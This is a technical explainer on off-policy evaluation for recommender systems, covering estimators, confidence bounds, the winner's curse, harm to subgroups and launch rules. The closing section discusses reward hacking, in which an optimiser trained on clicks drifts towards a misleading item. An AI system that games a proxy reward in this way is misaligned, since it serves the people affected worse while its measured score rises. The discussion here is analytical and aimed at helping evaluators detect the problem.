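A generative recommender may build a list one item at a time, so the log records the probability of the order in which it picked the items. If users respond to the set of items regardless of order, the correct propensity is the sum of the probabilities of every order that gives the same set, and ten items have 3.6 million orders. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2026) merges partial lists that contain the same items, which leaves only 1,024 subsets for ten items. The method is exact if the recommender's next choice depends only on which items it has already picked. It does not cover recommenders that also use the order of earlier picks, or pages where position affects the reward.

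Many services have the opposite problem, because they always show their top-scoring list. The usual remedy is to randomise the lists before collecting data. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses the randomness in users' clicks instead. Its method weights each reward that follows a click, such as a purchase, by the probability that the user clicks the item under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. An item near the bottom of the old list still gets some clicks, so it supplies evidence.

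This assumes that what people do after clicking does not depend on the rest of the list. It also requires a model of how likely people are to click each item at each position, including positions where the old policy never put it. If the reward is the click itself, the method adds nothing, because its estimate is only as good as the click model. Tanaka and colleagues' simulations used six items. Their test on Kuaishou logs used ten items and simulated clicks, and some bias remained when both policies were deterministic.

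### Weighting features instead of items

Evaluators can also keep weights small by computing them for groups of items, defined by features such as genre or by learned clusters. A group's weight is the new policy's probability of showing any item in the group divided by the old policy's. Suppose B is a group of 100 similar songs, each of which the old policy shows 0.2% of the time, and the new policy gives all of B's 70% to one of them. That song's own weight is 350, while the group's is 3.5.

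The estimate is right if every song in the group has the same expected reward for a given user. If the favoured song has a click rate of 18% and the group averages 15%, the estimate is 0.7 × 0.03 = 0.021 too low, which is most of the new policy's advantage in the running example. The estimate will therefore be too low for a policy that is good at picking the best song in each group. Tanaka and colleagues point out that the technique also depends on features recorded in advance.

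### Carousels

Many streaming services show carousels, rows of items that users scroll past vertically and swipe through horizontally. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (Kang, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which 87 people chose films from screens of ten rows with 15 films each. People did not go through the rows in the order a cascade requires, and they often looked at films without reading the row's title.

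The study also found that, even among films people had looked at, the chance of a click varied from row to row, although the rows were in random order. The layout affected people's choices as well as their attention, which is a problem for any estimator that treats clicks as preferences.

The list estimators above assume that the whole list is visible, but most of a carousel page is off screen until the user scrolls or swipes. Kang's off-policy method for carousels was still a plan in 2026. One option is to estimate which items a user probably considered and treat them as a single list, and another is to treat the page as a list of lists.

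Carousel evaluation currently relies on ranking scores. In *Revisiting N2DCG*, Kang, de Leon-Martinez and colleagues (2026) revised a score that gives less credit to relevant items in places where people rarely look. The original version used an attention pattern from web search and compared each page with an ideal page that did not keep items within their rows' categories. Kang and colleagues report that the new version fits the gaze data better. However, when evaluators apply such scores to logged clicks, the scores do not correct for what the old policy chose to show.

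### New items from a new candidate generator

Most large recommenders work in two stages. A candidate generator cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist, and a ranker chooses from it. When a team replaces the generator, the ranker may show items that the old generator never shortlisted for that user, so the log has no rewards for them. Randomising the old ranker's choices would not have helped, because the ranker could choose only from the old generator's shortlist.

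Suppose a new generator adds item C, which users click 20% of the time, and the new policy shows A 30%, B 30% and C 40% of the time. The new policy's true value is 0.03 + 0.045 + 0.08 = 0.155. Plain IPS gives 0.075, which is below the old policy's 0.110, because C contributes nothing to the estimate.

*Off-Policy Evaluation of Candidate Generators in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) proposes two fixes. The intersection method treats the new policy as if it chose only among items that both generators offer, and scales up the probabilities of those items. In this example, the policy would then choose A half the time and B half the time, which gives an estimate of 0.125. The method assumes that new items earn about as much as the shared ones.

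The proxy method groups each new item with similar old ones and uses the old items' rewards. If C resembles B, the method applies B's reward to C's 40% as well as B's own 30%, and the estimate is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.135. The remaining error comes from C being better than B.

A reward model can remove it without being accurate about either item. Suppose the model predicts 0.10 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.17 for C, underrating both B and C by 0.03. The direct estimate is 0.134. B's observed click rate is 0.03 higher than predicted. Applying that correction to the 70% that B represents adds 0.021, which gives the true value of 0.155. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the model needs to be right only about the difference between a new item and its stand-ins.

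They tested this on the ZOZOTOWN fashion data by deleting 40 of the 80 items from the random policy's log and estimating the value of a policy that could show all 80. The ordinary doubly robust estimator had a mean squared error of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶. The intersection version cut that by 68% and the proxy version by 71%, so most of the benefit came from the simpler intersection version. Grouping the old items into 20 clusters worked better than 5 or 40. The deleted items were the last 40 in the catalogue. A real new generator adds items it predicts users will like, so its additions may differ more from the old items.

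### CASP and the price of caution

A team choosing among several combinations of generator and ranker may prefer one whose estimate does not depend on such guesses. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, gives each combination the score

doubly robust estimate − λ × average squared weight,

and picks the highest. The average squared weight, or "support burden", measures how heavily a policy relies on choices that the old system rarely made. The constant λ sets how much the team is willing to give up for better-supported choices.

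In the original two-item example, the burden is 1 for the old policy and 2.56 for the new one. With the λ of 0.05 that Chapagain uses for the main comparisons, the new policy scores 0.135 − 0.128 = 0.007 and the old one 0.110 − 0.05 = 0.060, so CASP would keep the old policy. It would choose the new one only for λ below 0.016. A sensible λ depends on the size of the rewards, which average around 0.7 in Chapagain's simulations. The penalty doesn't shrink as the log grows, so CASP would still reject the better policy after a hundred million showings, even though the estimate would be nearly exact. Chapagain recommends trying a range of values and taking the smallest one that removes policies with unacceptable support.

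The method is most convincing where a policy has no support. Chapagain built a two-stage recommender on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, and invented the logging probabilities because the data have none.

| Selection rule | Estimated value | Support burden | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest doubly robust estimate | 0.888 | 658,000,000 | 352 |
| CASP | 0.831 | 39.6 | 213 |

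The policies with the highest estimates put about 65% of their probability on choices that could not appear in the simulated log. The importance weights are enormous because the calculation replaces zero propensities with a tiny positive number. Nobody knows which policy is better, but the 0.888 estimate relies mostly on a reward model's predictions.

Effective sample size was misleading here because evaluators calculate it only from logged items. The average weight would have revealed the problem, since it should have been about 0.35 instead of 1.

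In four sets of simulations where the true values were known, CASP's choices averaged 0.715, against 0.718 for the rule that took the highest estimate. Caution lowered the average only slightly, but CASP did not find better policies. It can also work against the purpose of a new generator, which is often to show people things the old one missed.

### Weights that multiply over a session

In a session, each recommendation can affect what the user does next and therefore what the policy chooses next. At step t, counting from 0, wₜ is the importance weight and rₜ is the reward. The discount is γ.

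The probability of a whole session is the product of the policy's choice probabilities and the probabilities of the user's responses. The response probabilities depend on what the user saw, not on which policy chose it, so they cancel when the evaluator divides the session's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. This leaves the product of the weights, and multiplying the session's total reward by it gives an unbiased estimate.

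Step-wise importance sampling drops the weights that are not needed. A reward at step t cannot depend on items shown later, and the later weights average 1, so leaving them out does not change the average. With Wₜ = w₀ × w₁ × … × wₜ, each session contributes

W₀r₀ + γW₁r₁ + γ²W₂r₂ + …

and the estimate is the average over sessions. This is the cascade calculation again, except that the order of events now guarantees what was an assumption about readers.

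The long products of weights remain, so ten consecutive showings of B still carry a weight of about 276,000. The new policy would produce such a run in 2.8% of ten-step sessions, but only about one in ten million logged sessions contains one. If the steps are independent, the effective sample size is 39% of the logged sessions for the first reward and 1 in 12,200 for the tenth.

The sequential doubly robust estimator uses a model to reduce the noise. Let Q̂ₜ be the model's prediction of all reward from step t onwards, given the item in the log, and V̂ₜ the same prediction averaged over what the new policy would show. Working backwards from the end of the session, the evaluator calculates

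Dₜ = V̂ₜ + wₜ × (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂ₜ),

where D is zero after the last step. Each step starts from the model's prediction, then corrects it by the weighted difference between what followed in the log and what the model expected. Substituting each D into the one before gives the full formula, in which the session contributes the sum over t of

γᵗ × [Wₜ(rₜ − Q̂ₜ) + Wₜ₋₁V̂ₜ],

with the weight before the first step set to 1.

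In a two-step session, the user clicked B and then ignored A. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B. For the last step, V̂ is 0.114 and D is 0.114 + 0.375 × (0 − 0.10) = 0.0765. For the first step, V̂ is 0.2166 and Q̂ is 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.114 = 0.2226, so D is 0.2166 + 3.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.0765 − 0.2226) = 3.18. Any single session's figure will be far from the true value, here 0.2565, but the average over many sessions is right.

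In *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under the Cascade Behavior Model*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2022) derived the same correction for lists by treating each position as a step. The correction remains unbiased under the cascade assumption and reduces noise if the model is reasonably accurate.

As with single items, the estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the model is correct. But errors in the propensities now multiply across steps. If each estimated propensity is 10% too low, a ten-step weight is 2.9 times as large as it should be.

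### YouTube's early compromise

To avoid long products of ratios, Chen and colleagues weighted each training example in YouTube's 2018 system by the current step's ratio alone, which added some bias but reduced noise. They had to estimate the propensities with a second network because the logs came from many older recommenders, and they capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52%, possibly because the policy learned from a few lucky examples with huge weights.

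YouTube also tested choosing items at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, from a shortlist of likely ones. This did not noticeably change watch time. When 5% of users received such recommendations and a model learned from their responses, watch time under that model rose by 0.07%. All these results come from live tests, so YouTube used weights to train its policy but did not have to rely on them to evaluate it.

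### The Yambda-5B study

Matveev and colleagues tried to do both from logs. They used Yambda-5B, a public set of five billion music-listening events, and held out the last week for testing. The reward was the mix of likes and listening described earlier, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

They compared three recommenders with the same architecture, starting point, data and training time. The first learned to predict the next recommended track, and the second learned only from tracks that users liked or played to the end. The third used REINFORCE, as YouTube had, but multiplied up to ten weights where YouTube had kept one.

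The evaluation needed two more models. One estimated the logging policy by learning which track the old system would play next. The other, a user feedback model, predicted whether a user would like a track and how much of it they would play.

| Recommender | Step-wise estimate | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next track | 1.307 | 0.528 | 0.605 |
| Liked or completed tracks only | 1.332 | 0.538 | 0.618 |
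| REINFORCE | 1.468 | 0.540 | 0.631 |

The old system's actual return in the test week was 0.5855. REINFORCE ranks first in every column, but its lead over the second-best recommender is 10% by the step-wise estimate, 2% by the doubly robust one and 0.2% by the direct method. The three estimates are not independent, because the doubly robust one uses the same estimated propensities as the step-wise estimate and the same feedback model as the direct method.

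The step-wise figures are clearly too high. The next-track recommender largely imitates the old system, yet its estimate is 2.2 times the old system's return. Matveev and colleagues attribute this to clipped weights and an imperfect estimate of the logging policy, but clipping can only lower the total, because it reduces the weights on rewards that are never negative. The estimated propensities are therefore the likely cause. If the next-track recommender predicts the old system's choices better than the estimated logging policy does, its weights on logged tracks will average more than 1, and its score will rise even if its recommendations are no better.

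The direct method puts all three recommenders below the old system. Matveev and colleagues do not give a direct-method estimate for the old system, which would show whether the feedback model underestimates returns in general. They favour the doubly robust figures partly because these are closest to the old system's return of 0.5855. That is reassuring for the next-track recommender, but a policy that is supposed to be better would not necessarily have a similar return.

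The feedback model's average error of 0.034 in predicted reward is also a poor guide to its accuracy. If users liked 1.13% of tracks in the test week, as in the data overall, a model that made the same listening predictions but never predicted a like would have an average error of at most 0.029. Yet the feedback model is much better than chance at ranking tracks by how likely users are to like them, which the average error does not show.

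The choice of estimator also affected design decisions, such as where to cap the training weights. The doubly robust estimate was 0.6306 with a cap of either 0.5 or 10, but the step-wise estimate was 26% higher with the lower cap.

The study did not include a live test. Matveev and colleagues say that offline evaluation cannot fully replace one, and they plan to compare their offline measures with A/B results on a short-video service. Until then, the study is good evidence that REINFORCE changed the policy in ways that raise its offline estimates, but weak evidence about how much listeners would gain.

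### Simulated users

A feedback model becomes a user simulator when it runs in a loop. The policy recommends an item, the model generates a response, the response joins the user's history, and the policy chooses again. A team can run millions of sessions this way without affecting real users.

Matveev and colleagues also used their simulator to choose recommendations. At each step the policy generated several possible continuations of up to eight tracks, the feedback model scored them, and the system played the first track of the highest-scoring one. More continuations led to higher predicted returns for all three recommenders. They note that this is not independent evidence of better recommendations, because the same model selected the tracks and scored the result. They still regard the rise as meaningful, since an uninformative model might have produced a nearly flat curve.

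A policy's simulated reward can rise because of prediction errors alone. Suppose every track has a true reward of 0.10, and the simulator's predictions are typically off by 0.02, some too high and some too low. The highest of 4 predictions averages about 0.121, and the highest of 100 about 0.150. A policy that picks the highest prediction therefore appears to improve as it considers more tracks, while its real reward stays at 0.10. Training against a simulator has the same effect, because it moves the policy towards choices whose reward the simulator overestimates.

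Grading with a second simulator, fitted to different users, removes errors that come from chance, but not errors that both simulators learn from the same logging policy. If the old system showed B mostly to keen users and the log does not record which users were keen, both simulators will overrate B.

A simulator's designers can also build in assumptions that favour the method they are testing. McInerney and colleagues first tested their estimator on simulated listeners for whom one bad track always spoiled the next, the kind of behaviour it was designed to handle. They acknowledged that this assumption would affect the comparison and relied on the live experiment as a check.

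A team can check a simulator more rigorously by having it predict the results of past A/B tests. The team fits the simulator to data from before a test, runs both versions through it, and compares the predicted difference with the measured one. The tests should include some where the new version lost, since a simulator that predicts a gain for every change would otherwise look accurate. They should also include changes as large as the one the team is considering.

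In the shuffling experiment, playing tracks that sounded similar led to slightly fewer skips than random shuffling, but also to slightly shorter sessions (697 seconds against 702). To predict the shorter sessions, a simulator would have to model when people stop listening, but the Yambda-5B feedback model predicts only likes and the share of each track played.

Passing such a test shows that a simulator works for policies like those in the past experiments. A policy trained against the simulator may be quite different, because training searches for recommendations that the simulator scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

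## How sure an estimate must be before it supports a launch

In the running example, the estimate from 1,000 logged showings exactly matched the new policy's true click rate of 0.135, but only because the example gave each item its average number of clicks. An estimate from a real log of this size would typically be off by about 0.019, its standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.098 to 0.172. Over many logs, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true click rate. This interval also contains the old policy's click rate of 0.110, so the apparent gain could be due to chance.

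### Comparing two policies on the same log

A launch decision depends on the difference between the policies, which a team can estimate directly. If the old policy collected the log, the team multiplies each reward by its importance weight minus 1. A click on A then counts as −0.625 and a click on B as +2.5, so the estimated gain is (30 × 2.5 − 80 × 0.625)/1,000 = 0.025. Its standard error is about 0.015, and the 95% interval runs from −0.004 to 0.054.

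The difference is less noisy than the new policy's own value because the two policies' estimates share much of their error. If the log happens to contain unusually keen users, both estimates rise, and subtracting one from the other removes part of the error. In general,

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 × Cov(new, old).

The table gives the number of logged showings needed to separate the two policies when every estimate equals its true value.

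| Comparison, using 95% intervals | Showings needed |
|---|---|
| The two policies' separate intervals do not overlap | 5,130 |
| The new policy's interval excludes 0.110, treated as known | 2,220 |
| The interval for the difference excludes zero | 1,340 |
| The same, with the best constant baseline (0.14) | 1,150 |

With 1,340 showings, the interval barely excludes zero when the estimate equals the true gain, so about half of logs that size would fail the test. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about 2,740 showings.

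*Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) develops this method for recommenders, including cases where a third, more random policy collected the log. Its simulations used 5 to 15 items and between 800 and 1.6 million showings. The paired estimates detected real differences more often than separate intervals did, and the version with the best baseline had the smallest errors. In a second simulation, where the true difference was only 0.005, separate intervals overlapped every time. These offline results come from simulated data, so they do not show how well the method predicts live results from a real service's log.

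The live tests ran two policies trained with the method against the existing system on a short-video platform, each for 14 days. One policy maximised a cautious estimate of its own value, and the other maximised a cautious estimate of its improvement over the production policy.

| Change, 95% interval | Trained on own value (6.4 million users) | Trained on the difference (14.8 million users) |
|---|---|---|
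| Reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.14% to +0.32% |
| Engaging users | −0.12% to +0.12% | 0.00% to +0.19% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | −0.04% to +0.06% |

Both policies raised the reward they were trained on, and neither detectably changed retention. The second policy's apparent advantage may reflect its larger test, which had more than twice as many users. Its gain of about 0.1% in engaging users would have been too small for the first test to detect, and the tests did not compare the two policies directly.

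Pairing helps only if the two estimates tend to rise and fall together. If the policies rarely show the same items, the difference between the estimates can be noisier than either estimate alone.

### When the usual interval is too narrow

These intervals assume that the estimate's errors are normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when a few rewards carry very large weights.

In the earlier case, the old policy shows B only 2% of the time, which gives B a weight of 35. A log of 1,000 showings would contain three clicks on B on average, but about 5% of logs would contain none. From a log with none, the evaluator would estimate a value of about 0.030, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.036, even though the true value is 0.135. The interval is narrow because the evaluator calculates it from the same log, which contains none of the large values that make the estimate uncertain. Across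 all logs of this size, the nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 85% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that missed it would be too low. If the rare events were complaints instead of clicks, the same problem would make a harmful policy look safe.

Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019), in *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, measured the problem on 2,400 intervals from 40 datasets. Intervals based on the normal distribution should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so 91.2% of the time. Their own method reached 97.5%. A very cautious alternative reached 99.6%, but its intervals were typically 2.89 times as wide as theirs. Their method considers every distribution of weights and rewards that fits the log reasonably well and has an average weight of 1, so it can allow for a large weight that is missing from the log.

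That method's guarantee holds only for large logs. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) found that it missed too often at very high confidence levels. Normal intervals can work well when the weights are moderate. In simulations from *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026), 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time for policies that kept every option's probability well above zero.

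None of these intervals accounts for errors in the propensities. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, replaced exact propensities with estimated ones, and the share of test settings in which IPS failed rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%. The intervals also assume that the team fixed the sample size in advance (*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, 2022), so checking daily until the interval excludes zero makes false alarms more common.

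### Lower bounds and pessimistic selection

A team worried about launching a worse policy can calculate a lower bound that the new policy's true value should exceed in, say, 95% of logs. The simplest bounds that hold for any log size use only the largest possible weighted reward, so they become useless when that reward is enormous. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) notes that if the old policy gives each choice a probability of about 0.1, the weighted reward from a ten-step session can reach 10¹⁰.

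*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that shrinks large values instead. It replaces each weighted reward x with ln(1 + λx)/λ, where the team fixes the constant λ before looking at the results. With λ = 0.126, a click on B counts as 2.9 instead of 3.5, while a weighted reward of 350 would count as only 30. The smoothed rewards in the running example average 0.116. Subtracting a safety margin of ln(20)/(λ × 1,000) = 0.024 gives a 95% lower bound of 0.093.

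| Method | 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.104 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.126 | 0.093 |
| Betting bound, no constant to choose | 0.078 |
| Empirical Bernstein (uses the variance and the largest weight) | 0.053 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Hoeffding (uses only the largest weight) | 0 |

The betting bound comes from *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025). It tests each possible click rate using a hypothetical gambler who would be unlikely to make much money if that rate were correct. It rejects the rates at which the gambler would have made a lot of money on this log.

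All six bounds are below the old policy's 0.110, so none shows that the new policy is better. Unlike the fixed penalty in CASP, these safety margins shrink as the log grows.

Pessimistic selection means choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound. Ryu and colleagues explain that this helps because a bad policy with a very noisy estimate has a good chance of ranking first by luck, and a lower bound penalises the noise. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), the log then needs to cover only the good candidates well.

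Pessimistic selection is a weaker test than requiring proof of improvement. With λ = 0.126, logarithmic smoothing gives estimates of 0.104 for the old policy and 0.116 for the new one, before subtracting the safety margin. The margin is the same for both, so pessimistic selection picks the new policy, even though its lower bound is below 0.110.

Sakhi and colleagues compared methods for selecting a policy in 110 scenarios built from classification datasets. Each scenario had four candidates, including the policy that had collected the data. Selecting by ordinary estimates sometimes led to a policy worse than the one that had collected the data, while pessimistic selection never did. Logarithmic smoothing, a pessimistic method, found the best policy about as often as the better of the two ordinary estimators.

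Kuzborskij and colleagues found a similar advantage on eight datasets, where choosing a policy by their lower bound gave average rewards of 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.21 to 0.91 for choosing by a doubly robust estimate. But in one experiment with 5,000 records, two of the four bounds were too loose to select any policy. In another, all four bounds stayed below the true value in each of 100 trials, so they were more cautious than necessary.

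A team that launches only when the paired 95% interval lies wholly above zero will miss some real improvements. It would reject the new policy in the running example about 60% of the time. Testing more candidates makes such misses more likely, because the team has to divide its allowed error rate among them. With 20 candidates and a total allowance of 5%, each candidate needs an estimated gain of about 0.041, which a policy with a true gain of 0.025 would reach on only 13% of logs.

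### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose a team estimates the gains of 20 candidates that are all as good as the old policy, and the estimates have independent standard errors of 0.015. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking candidate will appear about 0.028 better than it is. This overestimate, known as the winner's curse, is larger than the real gain in the running example.

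If the candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the expected overstatement:

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is 1.87 for 20 candidates. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 0.005 and the errors one of 0.015, h² is 10%. The winner then appears about 0.030 better than the average candidate but is really only 0.003 better.

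Candidates evaluated on the same log usually have correlated errors. An error that raises every estimate equally does not affect which candidate wins, so with a correlation of 0.8, the overstatement for 20 equally good candidates falls from 0.028 to about 0.013. The winner's estimate still includes the shared error, which is typically also about 0.013. If the team chose its candidates before seeing the log, the shared error averages out to zero over many logs. But if the team designed them to show more of B because B did unusually well in this log, the shared error will make them all look too good.

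Training a policy on the log is a more extreme version of the same problem, because training searches an enormous number of policies. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that a bound for one fixed policy is not valid for a policy optimised on the same data.

The simplest remedy is to pick the winner on one log and estimate its gain on another. In the example with 20 equally good candidates, the fresh estimate would average zero. Splitting one log in half raises the standard error from 0.015 on the full log to 0.021 on each half. If the winner fails, the team must not test the runner-up on the same fresh data, because that starts the selection again.

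Fresh data does not help if a reward model supplies the missing outcomes. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a system that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work. They designed the data so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard model-based evaluation reported gains of around 60%. Like a second simulator, a second model fitted to separate data does not solve this, because both models may shrink their predictions for rare choices towards zero. The remedy is importance weighting on held-out data with known propensities. Bastani and colleagues note that one of the original refugee-matching teams has since used such methods to confirm real gains.

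Li tested policies fitted and evaluated on the same data. Fitting the reward model on separate data, while still training the policy on the evaluation data, made the estimates more optimistic. Keeping the policy's training data separate as well cut the bias by 58% to 92% in eight simulated settings. However, this approach measures how well the training method works on part of the data, so a team that then retrains on the whole log launches a policy it has not tested.

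In simulations, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found that uncorrected estimates were best for choosing the better option but often overstated its performance. They also warn that overly cautious corrections can lead managers to reject beneficial changes. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, offer a compromise that adds a little randomness to the selection and then corrects the winner's interval for that selection, with little loss in the quality of the choice.

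### Who gains and who loses

With a million logged showings, the standard error of the estimated gain falls to about 0.0005. The team would then know the average gain precisely but nothing about how the gain varies across users.

Suppose a fifth of the service's users mainly want A.

| | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fifths of users | 8.75% | 18% | 0.106 | 0.152 |
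| One fifth of users | 15% | 3% | 0.126 | 0.066 |
| Everyone | 10% | 15% | 0.110 | 0.135 |

The overall figures are the same as before, but the smaller group's click rate falls by almost half. If the log records each user's group, the team can estimate the change for each group separately. About 200 of the 1,000 showings would come from the smaller group, giving an estimated change of −0.060 with a 95% interval from −0.099 to −0.021. The team could therefore detect the harm to this group before it could confirm the overall gain. But if the team checks many groups, luck becomes a problem again. With 20 unaffected groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero.

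When the team does not know which groups to check, it can look at how outcomes are distributed across users. A quantile is the value below which a given share of users fall, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average among those users. Here the median user's click rate rises from 0.106 to 0.152, while the average among the worst-off fifth falls from 0.106 to 0.066.

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows how to estimate measures such as quantiles and CVaR from a log. For each possible outcome value, the evaluator uses importance weights to estimate the share of outcomes at or below it under the new policy. Together these shares describe the whole distribution, from which the evaluator can calculate the measures. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends pessimistic selection to many of these measures.

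A recommender team has to apply them to each user's total over many showings, because a single showing produces only a click or no click. The weights then multiply across showings, as they do for sessions, so the estimates become much noisier. Some of the spread in users' totals is also due to chance. If every user sees ten items and has a 13.5% chance of clicking each one, 23% of users will click nothing.

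Comparing distributions can also miss harm to a previously well-served group. If the smaller group had clicked A 20% of the time and B 5%, and the overall rates were unchanged, its click rate would have fallen from 0.170 to 0.095. The worst-off fifth of users would have had a rate of 0.095 under both policies, so CVaR would show no harm. Detecting the harm would require comparing the same group under both policies.

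### A launch rule based on costs

A fixed confidence level can be arbitrary. In the running example, the paired two-sided 95% interval includes zero, so a team using it would not launch, but a team using the one-sided 95% lower bound on the same difference would, because that bound is +0.0007. The choice of threshold should depend on how much harm would come from launching a worse policy and from holding back a better one.

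Let G be the expected gain per showing, counting the cases where the new policy is worse as zero, and let L be the expected loss, counting the cases where it is better as zero. A team should launch if

T × G > h × R × L + K,

where T is the number of showings the policy will serve if it succeeds, R is the number it will serve before the team notices a failure and rolls back, h is how many gained clicks it takes to make up for one lost click, and K is the cost of switching, measured in clicks.

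To calculate G and L, a team needs an idea of how large gains usually are, which it can base on its past experiments. Suppose true gains have averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.005. An estimate of 0.025 with a standard error of 0.015 then implies a likely gain of only about 0.0026, because most estimates that high are largely luck. The probability that the new policy is better is 71%, compared with 95% if the team ignores its past results. G is 0.0034 and L is 0.0009.

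If the policy would serve a million showings whether or not it succeeded, and gained and lost clicks mattered equally, launching would be worth about 2,600 clicks before switching costs. Without those costs, launching would be worthwhile unless a lost click mattered about four times as much as a gained one. A quick rollback would strengthen the case for launching.

This calculation treats all users alike. In the example with two groups, the larger group gains 0.037 clicks per showing overall and the smaller group loses 0.012. If the team thinks a click lost by the smaller group matters more than about three times as much as one gained by the larger, it should not launch, even if it knows these figures exactly.

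The team can also run a live experiment instead of launching or rejecting the policy. An experiment on 5% of traffic limits the harm if the policy is worse, so it needs much weaker evidence than a full launch.

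## What counts as reward hacking in a recommender

The third premise of the launch argument is that the reward still tracks the goal once the system optimises it. More accurate reward estimates cannot establish this. Suppose the service adds item C, a video with a misleading title. Users click it on 20% of showings, but only a quarter of those who click are glad they did. For A and B, suppose this time that 80% of those who click are glad.

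| | Clicks per showing | Satisfied clicks per showing |
|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Item B | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Item C | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Old policy (80% A, 20% B) | 0.110 | 0.088 |
| New policy (30% A, 70% B) | 0.135 | 0.108 |
| Policy that shows only C | 0.200 | 0.050 |

A policy that showed only C would raise clicks by 82% and cut satisfied clicks by 43%. A team that judged it only by clicks would approve it, even if they could predict clicks perfectly or ran a large randomised experiment.

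The damage may not appear until late in training. A policy that learns from clicks might first move from A towards B, which raises the values in both columns of the table, and only later move to C. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern in earlier experiments, where the true reward rose along with its stand-in and then suddenly collapsed. The paper warns that early success can lead designers to trust a reward that later fails.

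### A definition based on any disagreement

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. They call the reward that the system optimises the proxy and the one its designers care about the true reward. Here the proxy is clicks and the true reward is satisfied clicks. The two are "hackable" if there is any pair of policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

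where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's values under the two rewards. The old policy and the policy that shows only C meet this condition. With only A and B in the catalogue, the rewards would be unhackable, because satisfied clicks would always be 80% of clicks.

Very few rewards are unhackable. Suppose C satisfied users on 15% of showings instead of 5%, making it the best item by both clicks and satisfied clicks. A policy that shows A 49% of the time and C 51% would still earn slightly more clicks than one that always shows B (0.151 against 0.150 per showing), but fewer satisfied clicks (0.116 against 0.120). To rule out every such reversal, C would have to satisfy users on exactly 16% of showings, which is 80% of its click rate, the same share as for A and B.

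Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a policy's probabilities can vary freely, even within a small range, a proxy that gives at least some policies different scores is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This remains true when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered.

More proxies are safe from reward hacking when a team compares only a fixed list of policies. If the options are always showing A, always showing B and always showing C, and C satisfies 15%, clicks and satisfaction agree on the order. Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any finite list, some proxy differs from the true reward, for example by treating two policies as equal, but never reverses its order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line, as they do when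 they differ only in how often they show B instead of A. On such a line, any reward must always rise, always fall or stay flat as B's share grows. Even where a safe proxy exists, a team would need to know the true reward to recognise it.

Whether an incomplete reward is harmful depends on how much it leaves out. For example, suppose a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. A reward that covers two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that covers only the attic will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

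Almost any reward for a large recommender is hackable in this sense, so a team that used the definition as a launch test would reject almost everything. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies with few clicks and high satisfaction, which training on clicks would be unlikely to find, and a reward can be hackable without any policy exploiting it. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

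### A definition based on the old policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. For a launch decision, the natural choice would be the old policy. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and choices that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

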